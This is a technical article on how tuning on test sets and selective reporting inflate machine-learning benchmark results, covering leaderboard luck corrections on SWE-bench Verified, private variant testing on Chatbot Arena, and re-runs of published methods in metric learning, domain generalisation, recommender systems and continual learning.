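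Other examples are harder to interpret. *MS MARCO* (2021), on a benchmark for search engines, took the system ranked first on 5,793 public queries and ranked it again on 45 private ones. Over many random resamplings it came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, but 45 queries are too few to tell overfitting from noise. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit, a more pessimistic view than that of Roelofs and colleagues. Part of its evidence is a selection of the competitions with the biggest gaps between public and private scores, which shows that large gaps occur but gives little indication of how often.

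Test scores are a particular concern when many submissions are evaluated on a small test set. The ARC Prize, a contest on visual puzzles, keeps 100 tasks private. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organisers' estimate that they had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks by 2024, and says that such reporting slowly leaks information. Even if contestants had fixed all 10,000 entries in advance, the standard guarantee for that case would allow errors of up to 25 percentage points on 100 tasks.

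### Rankings that carry over

Hardt, who also worked on the Kaggle study, argues that a benchmark's ranking of models is worth more than the accuracies it produces. According to his essay, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Researchers had spent a decade tuning those designs on ImageNet but not on ImageNot, so overfitting to ImageNet's test images can't explain their ranking.

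The models in these comparisons often differ widely in accuracy. In the rebuilt ImageNet study, AlexNet and the best model were 26 points apart. The ranking is less reliable among the top models. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the original images but tied on the new ones, where the original leader fell to third. Papers that report a new method usually claim a lead closer to 0.4 points than to 26.

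Hardt doesn't extend the argument to today's language models, for two reasons. Companies train them on crawls of the web, so outsiders don't know how much of a benchmark was in a model's training data, and a weaker model may lead because its training prepared it better for the test. Many language-model benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the strong ones.

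### How much of a leader's score is luck

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 GitHub repositories. A leaderboard entry is usually a language model combined with software that lets it work as an agent, so the score depends on the prompts and agent settings as well as the model. In February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, and two tied for first at 79.2%.

With 173 entries in place of K configurations, the leader's score is probably too high even if no entrant tuned anything on the test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess from the leaderboard's own results, using a resampling method they call RULER:

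1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry, and mark which entries solved which tasks.
2. Draw 268 of the 500 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it. Each row keeps the results of all 173 entries together, so entries that tend to solve the same tasks stay correlated.
3. Score and rank all the entries on the drawn tasks.
4. Take the entry that now comes first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones. The difference is the luck that helped it win this draw. Do the same for second place, third place and so on.
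5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
6. Multiply the averages by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck counts for more on 268 tasks than on 500. Subtract the result from the published score of whichever entry holds that place.

Each draw uses 268 tasks, which is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down. Drawing all 500 tasks would treat the small gaps between the leading entries as real, although they are partly luck. With fewer tasks, noise outweighs these gaps, and equally good entries change places as often as they should. There is no exact rule for the size of the draw. Draws of 12 to 144 tasks would give a larger correction for first place, between 1.3 and 1.9 points instead of 1.1.

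Two entries tie for the lead, so each gets the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.9 points, which lowers their scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. A single score at this level on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the correction is about half a standard error. It is similar in size to the smaller gains in the paired experiments on test tuning.

In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated excess of 0.9 points. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues conclude that a claim to the best result needs a lead larger than this excess. The standard is sensible, but the comparison with past records is rough because the estimate is for the leaderboard of February 2026, and most of those records were set on smaller ones. The previous record holder's score was probably too high as well, which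 cancels some of the bias in the gain. A record gain of 0.5 points may be genuine, but the leaderboard alone isn't enough evidence that it is.

The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. The method gives each entry a range of places covering the middle 80% of the draws. For both leaders, this range is first to sixth. The method then goes down the leaderboard, adding entries to a top tier as long as all their ranges share at least one place. The resulting tier has thirteen entries, and all their ranges include sixth place.

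The size of that tier depends on how it is calculated. It grows from 13 entries to 29 with ranges that cover 99% of draws, and shrinks to four if results on tasks from the same repository vary together instead of independently. The correction for first place hardly changes in the second case, so the estimate of 0.9 points is more robust than the count of 13 entries.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues checked the correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking entries on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other. The correction reduced the average size of the leader's error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations where they knew the true scores, it reduced the leader's excess over its true score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The method can overcorrect when the leader really is far ahead. In one two-model example with a true gap of ten points, it removed about 0.18 points when the real excess was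 below 0.01.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest corrections were on benchmarks with 50 tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks, so reducing it to half a point on SWE-bench Verified would take roughly 2,500 tasks.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

RULER can only correct for entries that appear on the leaderboard. If a company tests 30 versions and publishes one, the leaderboard doesn't show the other 29. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns these votes into ratings on a scale like that used in chess. A model rated 17 points above another would win about 52% of the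 votes between them, and one rated 100 points above would win about 64%.

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues recorded the unnamed models that appeared on the site and identified their makers. Meta had 27 private variants before its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Meta's total was 43 when the separate leaderboard for models that handle images was included. According to the conference version of the paper, one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public, which ranked second. Providers did not have to publish the scores of their other variants.

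The paper applies the best-of-K argument to ratings instead of accuracies, with luck coming from the limited number of votes. It illustrates this with a simulation but reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two different names, and the two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

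LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. LMArena, which runs the site, says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It objects that the simulation draws ratings from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that the spread alone determines the size of the gain. Its own simulation of identical models, described in *Feedback on Figure 7*, found an effect about a tenth as large. In its response, LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and says it fades as new votes arrive.

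The best-of-K formula supports LMArena's figure. If a model wins about half its votes, 3,000 votes give its rating a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models should be rated about 14 points too high. After 2,000 votes, when LMArena used to announce the ratings of models tested before release, the best of 27 would be rated about 16 points too high. These gains are small on the rating scale, but four models had ratings within the 17-point gap between Cohere's identical entries. LMArena also correctly points out that the margins of error of those two ratings overlap, but this uncertainty is why a provider gains by submitting the same model twice and publishing the higher score.

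Voters probably did prefer one of the two larger Cohere models to the other, since the 38-point gap between them is about twice its standard error. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help providers find their best models. The gain from luck shrinks as new votes come in, unlike on a fixed test set, while the gain from choosing a better variant lasts. But a provider that tested one variant is still competing against the best of 27, as in any comparison where only one side has tuned. LMArena has said that it will mark a published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the provider tested more than 10 models in parallel.

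### Tuning, leaked test items and harder data

A published score can be higher than a score on new data because researchers tuned on the test set, because the model met the test items during training, or because the new data are harder. From one pair of scores nobody can tell which. Each kind of evidence here removes some of these causes and leaves others in:

| Evidence | Tuning on the test set | Test items in the training data | Change in difficulty |
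|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test sets | Lowers the new score | Lowers the new score | Lowers the new score |
| Kaggle's public and private scores | Shows up as a gap | Raises both scores, so no gap | Removed by the random split |
| Resampling of SWE-bench Verified | Stays in the corrected score | Stays in the corrected score | None, as the tasks are the same |
| Private variants on Chatbot Arena | Shows up as a gain from picking the best | Raises ratings in the same way as real improvement | Prompts and voters change over time |

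The Kaggle comparison isolates the effect of tuning best, but it would miss a contestant who found the test answers online, because that contestant would do equally well on both parts. Resampling would miss both problems. If entrants tuned their agents on the 500 public tasks, or if a model's training data included the published fixes for them, every random draw would contain the same advantage. The corrected 78.3% would then still be too high as a forecast for new software problems, by an unknown amount.

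Training on data from Chatbot Arena can raise a model's score on similar prompts without any selection between variants. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures in which Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts with a language model as judge, its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. LMArena replies that a fixed set with an automatic judge doesn't represent votes by real people, so the result is limited evidence about Arena ratings. By Singh and colleagues' estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, so those companies would have had the most to gain from training on it.

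Hardt suggests fine-tuning each language model on the same task-specific data before scoring it, so that all of them are equally well prepared. This would make a comparison fairer when the models' past exposure to the benchmark is unknown, but it would not correct for one side's tuning on the test set.

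## Re-running published methods under one tuning protocol

A more direct way to correct for unequal tuning is to retune every method under the same conditions. Several research groups have tried this on whole fields. They take methods whose papers report steady gains, run them in the same code, and try the same number of configurations for each. They choose configurations without using the test set, then score the chosen models on it and check whether the newer methods still lead.

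A re-run tests claims that researchers published, whereas the controlled experiments mostly compared methods the experimenters chose themselves. But a re-run also corrects other faults in the original comparisons, such as mismatched networks and badly tuned older methods, so a gain can disappear for reasons unrelated to the test set.

### Metric learning

Metric learning, used in image search and face recognition, trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same class get similar embeddings. Methods differ mainly in their loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls pairs of images from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss, from the same year, requires an image to be closer, by a set margin, to one from its own class than to one from another class. Many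 later papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that most of the metric learning papers they examined had no validation set. The standard benchmarks put half of the classes in the training set and the other half in the test set. Researchers usually checked test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the best value. Some instead trained for a fixed number of steps without explaining how they chose it, and still tuned other hyperparameters on the test set.

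Musgrave and colleagues re-ran 13 loss functions from 2006 to 2019, one of them in two versions, which made 14 variants. For each variant they followed this procedure:

1. Divide the training classes into four groups. Train on three groups and validate on the fourth, in rotation, so that the validation classes are always new to the model, as the test classes will be.
2. Run 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation to find the hyperparameters with the highest average validation accuracy.
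3. Repeat the training ten times with those hyperparameters, score the models on the test classes, and report the average with a 95% confidence interval.

Every variant used the same pretrained network, embedding size and image cropping. The next table gives Precision@1, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Dataset | Network before training | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best newer variant | Lowest of the 14 |
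|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 (MultiSimilarity with mining) | 63.2 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 46.9 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 (CosFace) | 78.5 |
| SOP (products sold online) | 50.7 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 (ArcFace) | 71.0 |

The 14 variants are within five to seven points of each other on each dataset, and the contrastive loss has the highest score on CUB200. Musgrave and colleagues conclude that the trend since 2006 is roughly flat, which is fair as a description of scores by publication date, though the methods do differ. On the other two datasets, the best newer variant beats the contrastive loss by three to four points, and the confidence intervals mostly extend half a point or less on either side. These leads are real, but they are improvements of about 5%, where papers had reported more than 100%.

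The common protocol also disadvantaged at least one method. FastAP, a loss function from 2019, came last on two of the three datasets with the shared batch size of 32. When Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256 on CUB200, FastAP performed as well as the rest.

*Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) notes that the benchmarks still have no explicit validation set and that researchers often tune on the test set. It holds out half of the training classes for validation, but not all the methods in its comparison did the same. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) repeats the search of Musgrave and colleagues for its own loss and a few competitors, and leaves re-running all the recent losses to a future paper.

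### Domain generalisation and the three selection rules

Researchers in metric learning could build a suitable validation set by holding out some classes. This is much harder in domain generalisation, because the test data differ from the training data by design. PACS, a standard benchmark, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles, or domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth. A validation set drawn from the three training domains would not resemble the test data, and any labelled sample from the fourth domain would be test data.

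Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe three ways to choose a model:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold out a fifth of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain will be similar to the old ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** For each configuration, train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and score the model on it. Choose the configuration with the best average and retrain it on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
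- **Test-domain validation, or oracle selection.** Choose the model with labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow 20 looks per method, one for each configuration, and only at the end of training. They do not consider this a valid way to benchmark.

They argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, so it also needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Each method in the field makes a different assumption, so anyone who proposes a method should also say how to choose its settings. They call a method without such a rule "incomplete". Researchers may still use oracle selection to study an incomplete method if they label the results and do not compare them with baselines tuned without oracle selection.

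They built a software package called DomainBed to compare existing methods and used it to apply nine methods to seven image datasets, with 20 random configurations for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine methods was the baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training domains and trains on them in the ordinary way.

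| Selection rule | Plain baseline, average accuracy | Best other method | Baseline's place among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 3rd |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 4th |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 6th |

No method beat the baseline by more than a point under any rule. CORAL and MMD, which push the network to produce statistically similar features for every domain, came closest. With training-domain validation, the baseline also beat the best published result on each of four datasets, including PACS (85.7% to 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the baseline did so well because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They add that the same techniques might improve competing methods.

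Mixing selection rules makes MMD's lead look much larger. MMD is 0.5 points ahead of the baseline when both use oracle selection. If a paper compared MMD's oracle score of 69.4% with the baseline's training-domain score of 67.0%, the lead would appear to be 2.4 points.

Oracle selection in DomainBed uses a fifth of the test domain to choose the model and the rest to score it, so the reported score has no selection bias, unlike in ordinary test tuning. The baseline's gain of 1.9 points comes from choosing the model with images from the new domain, and it would carry over to more images from that domain. The gain varied widely by dataset. It was 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita, a set of photographs taken at different locations, but between −0.4 and 1.4 on the other five.

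### Objections to the rules

Colored MNIST shows how training-domain validation can fail. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

Suppose the third domain is the test domain. On validation data from the other two, a model that uses only colour scores about 85%, and one that uses only shape scores 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour model, which scores 10% on the test domain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) make the general objection in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* that a misleading pattern in the validation data also misleads model selection.

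The scores in DomainBed fit this account. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method designed to ignore patterns that change between domains, averaged 51.8% on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation, against 52.0% for the baseline. Under leave-one-domain-out selection, every method scored between 29% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM had a large lead only under oracle selection, which uses labelled data from the new domain. It reached 70.2% there, against 58.5% for the baseline. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) calls it unrealistic to assume access to such data, and instead chooses models on one whole environment kept separate from training and testing.

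Li and colleagues propose a selection rule for this kind of problem. They pair each validation image with another that has a different label but is similar in the features that distinguish the domains. In the combined validation set, colour no longer predicts the label. They balance the training data in the same way, and their method averages 71.2% on Colored MNIST without using the test domain. This supports the argument that a method needs its own selection rule, although the figure reflects both balanced training and balanced validation.

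*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises the opposite objection, to oracle selection. It argues that methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks have more freedom to fit the test data, so they can score better. The evidence from DomainBed is mixed. On Colored MNIST, IRM gained 18.4 points from oracle selection and the baseline only 6.5. But across the other six datasets, the baseline gained 1.2 points on average, in the middle of the range for the other methods (0.5 to about 1.8). The limit of 20 looks at the test data may have kept the advantage small, and researchers who run their own searches need not follow it.

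Hemati and colleagues' own results also show that a method's standing can depend on the selection rule. Their Hutchinson method tries to make the curvature of the loss similar in every domain. These are its average accuracies on four DomainBed datasets:

| Selection rule | Plain baseline | CORAL | Hutchinson | Hutchinson's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-domain-out | 66.6% | 67.7% | 68.5% | 1st |
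| Training-domain validation | 67.6% | 68.8% | 67.6% | 6th, tied with the baseline |
| Oracle selection | 68.0% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 3rd |

The main text gives the leave-one-domain-out results, and the appendix has the other two tables. A paper that printed only one of the three would give a very different impression depending on which one it was.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that test data can also influence the range of hyperparameters searched. A researcher can find which values work on the test domain, then run a search limited to those values that appears not to use test data. On two larger datasets, oracle selection, which directly picks the configuration with the best test score, gained 0.07 to 1.26 points over training-domain validation. Requiring one configuration to serve three test domains cut that gain by 35%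 to 79%.

Yu and colleagues also found that pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs already gives networks much of what some test domains require. On the Office-Home dataset, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for retraining the whole network. They therefore switched to networks pretrained without labels and used two test domains at a time on the larger datasets. On the same type of network, Fishr fell from third to eighth among ten methods, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Some published gains did hold up under the stricter protocol. SWAD, which looks for solutions that small changes to the parameters barely affect, ranked first in every table and beat the baseline by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

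### Domain generalisation in 2025 and 2026

Oracle selection is still common in papers on new methods. The main DomainBed table in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it. *PEER pressure* (2025) reports tuning on the target test data, following earlier work, and also shows that its method still beats its rivals when models are chosen on validation data. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends oracle selection as the more realistic choice, arguing that few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted the problem that anyone with unrestricted access to labelled data from the new domain could simply train on it.

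The plain baseline has improved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a paper from the same year in which a further-tuned baseline called ERM++ beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on phone sensor data, with models chosen using the training domains. None was significantly better than the plain baseline overall. ERM++ came closest in one of the two settings, where its 0.8-point lead was not statistically significant.

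In a larger re-run, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare eight specialised methods with the plain baseline. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random configurations, chose the one that did best on validation data from the training domains, and retrained it with two more seeds. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements.

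Their tables are more favourable to the methods than that summary. MOOSA, which gives the network extra puzzles to solve across the different inputs, beat the baseline's average accuracy in all ten comparisons where models trained on several domains. Its lead ranged from 1.0 points on judging speakers' sentiment to 8.3 points on diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). The results do support another of their conclusions, that no method is best everywhere. MBCD had the highest average on recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, five points above the baseline, but finished last on diagnosing motor faults.

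Zaveri (2026) asked in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* whether a better selection rule could be found without using the test domain. For eight test domains from two image benchmarks, Zaveri trained 64 configurations and scored them all on the test domain. On average, the configuration chose by training-domain validation scored 0.94 points below the best of the 64, and the one chosen by leave-one-domain-out selection scored 2.06 points below. Both gaps are probably overestimates, because the best of 64 scores is partly due to luck.

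Zaveri used these results to design a new rule for choosing a configuration. The rule takes the 16 configurations with the best training-domain validation scores and tests each by leaving out one training domain at a time. It then chooses the configuration with the highest average accuracy on the left-out domains minus the standard deviation of those accuracies, which penalises configurations that do well on some domains and badly on others. Because the design relied on test results, Zaveri then froze the rule and tried it on 14 domains from two other benchmarks.

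The new rule scored 0.097 points higher than training-domain validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It was better on five domains and worse on nine, although on all 14 it had chosen a configuration that did better by its own criterion. The experiment used one pretrained network and short training runs, so another rule might still work. The results suggest that imitating a change of domain during validation is not enough to choose better settings.

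### Recommender systems

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, that a user may like. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, searched the proceedings of six conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 papers that proposed neural networks for this task. They could reproduce the experiments in 12 of the papers with reasonable effort.

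Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept each paper's datasets and measures and added as many as 13 older or simpler methods for comparison. Some of these are based on similarity between users or items, and others are linear models. They tuned each of these methods on validation data by trying 50 configurations, 15 chosen at random and the rest by Bayesian optimisation. For all but one of the neural methods, they kept the published hyperparameters but chose the number of epochs again on validation data.

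Simple methods such as nearest neighbours beat eight of the 12 neural networks. With linear models and similar techniques included, only one neural method, Mult-VAE, was clearly better than all the others, and only on one dataset. The study required 41,000 trained models and 253 days of computing time.

It also found from the original code that at least five of the 12 had chosen the number of epochs on the test data. One of these was Neural Collaborative Filtering, which most later neural papers used as a baseline. The code for another, Deep Matrix Factorization, scored the model on the test data throughout training and reported the best value of each measure, whichever epoch it came from.

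The protocol was not equal for both sides and could have favoured either. If the original researchers had tuned their published settings on the test data, those settings would have helped the neural methods, because the re-run used the same datasets. The neural methods still mostly lost. But a neural method had to beat every simpler method, and the best of up to 13 scores is partly luck. One of the simpler methods, a linear model called EASE^R, appeared only in 2019, so the original researchers could not have compared their methods with it. These advantages for the simpler methods may have decided close cases, but they are unlikely to explain the result for NeuRec, which many of the simpler methods beat consistently on three of its four datasets.

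*A Thorough Performance Benchmarking on Lightweight Embedding-based Recommender Systems* (2024) cites experiments by Shehzad and colleagues in which the worst of the well-tuned models beat the best of the untuned ones. If so, a results table that mixes tuned and untuned methods is weak evidence of which method is better.

### How much of the lost gain comes from test tuning

Each of the three original re-runs changed several things besides how researchers chose their settings:

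| Re-run | Change in tuning | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues | Validation on held-out classes instead of the test set | One network, embedding size and cropping method for all; new code for the older losses |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 20 configurations of each method, with three selection rules | Larger network; stronger data augmentation; more training data on one dataset |
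| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 50 configurations of each simpler method; epochs chosen on validation data | More methods to compare against; some corrected data splits |

In metric learning, the other changes probably mattered more than tuning on the test set. The test set is half of CUB200, about 5,900 photographs, so a score near 65% has a standard error of 0.6 points. Picking the best of 50 equally good configurations on it would raise the score by at most about 1.4 points on average. Tuning could gain somewhat more by favouring settings that suit the bird species in the test set. Changing the pretrained network from GoogLeNet to BN-Inception raises accuracy on CUB200 from 41.1% to 51.1% before any metric learning. Musgrave and colleagues cite a widely read 2017 paper that claimed large gains with a stronger network than its competitors had used. In the code for a 2019 paper, they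 found an unreported step that added about two points on this dataset.

The older losses also had unfairly low scores. Some of these scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only a small fraction of the possible pairs and triplets in each batch and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is about 0.1. Later papers copied these results instead of re-running the losses. Re-running them with good code would have removed most of the reported improvement, even if everyone had continued to tune on the test set.

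In recommender systems, some faults had nothing to do with tuning. DELF, one of the five methods with epochs chosen on test data, did much better than the simpler methods on a dataset of music purchases. More than half of the test items in that dataset never appeared in the training data, and DELF tended to rank such items near the top of its lists. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues left those items out, DELF did worse than the linear models and similar techniques.

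Re-run results also depend on the search ranges their designers choose. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) suggests that these ranges are often incomplete and cannot replace experience with a method. The search may also leave out important choices, such as how to prepare the data or when to stop training. FastAP's low scores at a batch size of 32 are an example. Giving every method 20 or 50 tries is therefore only roughly fair, and a method with many settings may need more tries than a simple one to reach its best.

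A re-run can isolate the effect of test tuning only if it scores the same search under both selection rules, as Zhang and Zhao did with their own AutoML system. Among the original re-runs, only DomainBed comes close to this. Switching from training-domain validation to oracle selection in DomainBed raised every method's average score by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but no method led the baseline by more than a point under either rule.

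## What fixing hyperparameters in advance does to comparisons

Retuning every method takes a lot of compute. The recommender re-run alone required training 41,000 models. A researcher who fixes the hyperparameters in advance needs only one configuration per method and never has to use test scores to choose between configurations. Whether the comparison is fair then depends on where the fixed values came from and how well they suit each method.

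### Where fixed values come from

Some researchers use a software library's default hyperparameters, and others use values tuned on different datasets. Neither choice adds selection bias to a score on a new benchmark, as long as the people who picked the values had not seen results on that benchmark. This condition can fail unnoticed, because developers may have set a library's defaults using a popular dataset that researchers later use for testing.

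Many researchers instead copy the settings from an earlier paper. If the earlier researchers chose those settings on the same test set, copying them carries over part of the selection bias (inherited selection). In the bird example, suppose one paper tried three learning rates for Method A on the test photographs and published the best, 0.001. A second researcher copies that value, trains A once and scores it on the same 1,000 photographs. She tried only one configuration, but her score depends on the earlier choice among three.

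Retraining with a new random seed removes any advantage 0.001 got from a lucky seed, but not any advantage it has because it happens to suit the photographs in this test set. In Cawley and Talbot's cross-validation experiment, part of the bias remained after retraining and lowered the error by up to 1.19 points.

| Source of the fixed value | Selection bias in the score | What the score describes |
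|---|---|---|
| Library default | None, if the developers did not use this benchmark | The method as an untuned user gets it |
| Paper that tuned on this test set | Part of the earlier paper's bias | The method at a setting that suits this test set |
| Tuning on other datasets | None | The method with settings carried over to new data |

Even an unbiased score describes a method at one setting, which may be far from its best. Let a method's shortfall be the accuracy it loses at the fixed setting compared with its best setting. For two methods A and B, with each gap measured as A minus B,

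gap at the fixed settings = gap at the best settings − (shortfall of A − shortfall of B)

In the bird example, A trails B by 0.3 points when both are tuned on validation data. Fixing the learning rate at 0.1 lowers A's score by 0.5 points and B's by 1.5, so the gap becomes −0.3 − (0.5 − 1.5) = 0.7 and A leads.

A larger test set reduces the selection bias from tuning on test data, but not the shortfall from fixing a hyperparameter at a poor value. The model performs worse at that value, and more test data only measures the worse performance more precisely. The shortfall can also be much larger than selection bias. For example, an older metric-learning loss looked weak for years partly because its margin was badly set.

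### Carrying settings to new data in continual learning

In continual learning, a model learns several tasks in sequence and should not forget the earlier ones. In the class-incremental version, each task brings new classes, and the model must eventually tell all of them apart. Researchers usually tune a method by running the whole sequence many times with different hyperparameters, then report its accuracy on the same sequence with the best ones. Cha and Cho (2024) object in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* that this is impossible in practice, because the data for later tasks do not exist when training begins.

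They add that many studies skip the validation set and tune directly on the test data. Their examples include the papers that introduced BiC, WA, PODNet, DER and FOSTER, five of the nine methods they re-tested without pretrained networks. PyCIL, a code collection for the field, comes with "original" settings for several of these methods. A researcher who runs these settings unchanged on the datasets the methods' developers used for tuning is relying on choices made with test data, even without comparing any test scores.

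Cha and Cho propose tuning on one dataset and testing on another. For each method, they drew 30 random configurations, trained each with five different orders of the classes, and kept the one with the best validation results. They then applied it unchanged to a sequence with the same number of tasks, built from different classes or a different dataset. The study took more than 8,000 experiments.

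One comparison used 100 ImageNet classes for tuning and another 100 for testing, with ten tasks of ten classes each. Average accuracy is the mean over all ten stages, and final accuracy is the accuracy after the last task.

| Method | Average accuracy, tuning classes | Average accuracy, new classes | Final accuracy, tuning classes | Final accuracy, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC (2019) | 67.3% | 71.8% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
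| WA (2020) | 69.5% | 72.9% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| DER (2021) | 72.9% | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.2% |
| FOSTER (2022) | 72.0% | 68.4% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| MEMO (2022) | 71.3% | 71.4% | 57.9% | 61.9% |

FOSTER's average accuracy was 2.5 points higher than the older WA's on the tuning classes but 4.5 points lower on the new ones. Cha and Cho conclude from this measure that the newest methods are significantly inferior to older ones. The reversal doesn't hold throughout their study, though. FOSTER and MEMO still had higher final accuracy than WA on the new classes, and they beat WA on both measures when Cha and Cho tuned on half the classes of CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, and tested on the other half.

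The evidence on DER is more consistent. The papers on FOSTER, MEMO and a third method, BEEF, had all reported slightly better results than DER's. DER had the highest final accuracy in nine of ten comparisons on new data. With six tasks instead of ten, BEEF led DER by 2.5 points on the tuning classes but trailed it by 0.7 on the new ones. In other comparisons, BEEF failed to train with some random seeds.

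Cha and Cho's main conclusion is that most leading methods do not reproduce their reported performance. They don't print the published accuracies beside their own, so the conclusion rests on changes in how the methods rank. Moving to new data explains only part of these changes. In the ten-task comparison, DER already led FOSTER and MEMO on the classes used for tuning, so the leads that FOSTER and MEMO had reported over DER were gone before the dataset changed.

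Their experiments with pretrained networks show most clearly how much it matters which data the hyperparameters were tuned on. They tested six methods on the same 100 classes from ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. They did this once with hyperparameters tuned on photographs of birds and once with hyperparameters tuned on 100 different ImageNet-R classes.

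| Method | Final accuracy, settings tuned on birds | Final accuracy, settings tuned on other ImageNet-R classes |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Adam-Adapter | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| L2P | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| DualPrompt | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| EASE | 63.4% | 78.3% |

Both columns are free of selection bias, yet EASE is last in one and second in the other. Where the settings came from changed its accuracy by 15 points, but changed most other methods' accuracy by less than one point. Someone who has no data resembling the final task has reason to worry about EASE, while someone who can tune on similar data would rank it above four of the other methods.

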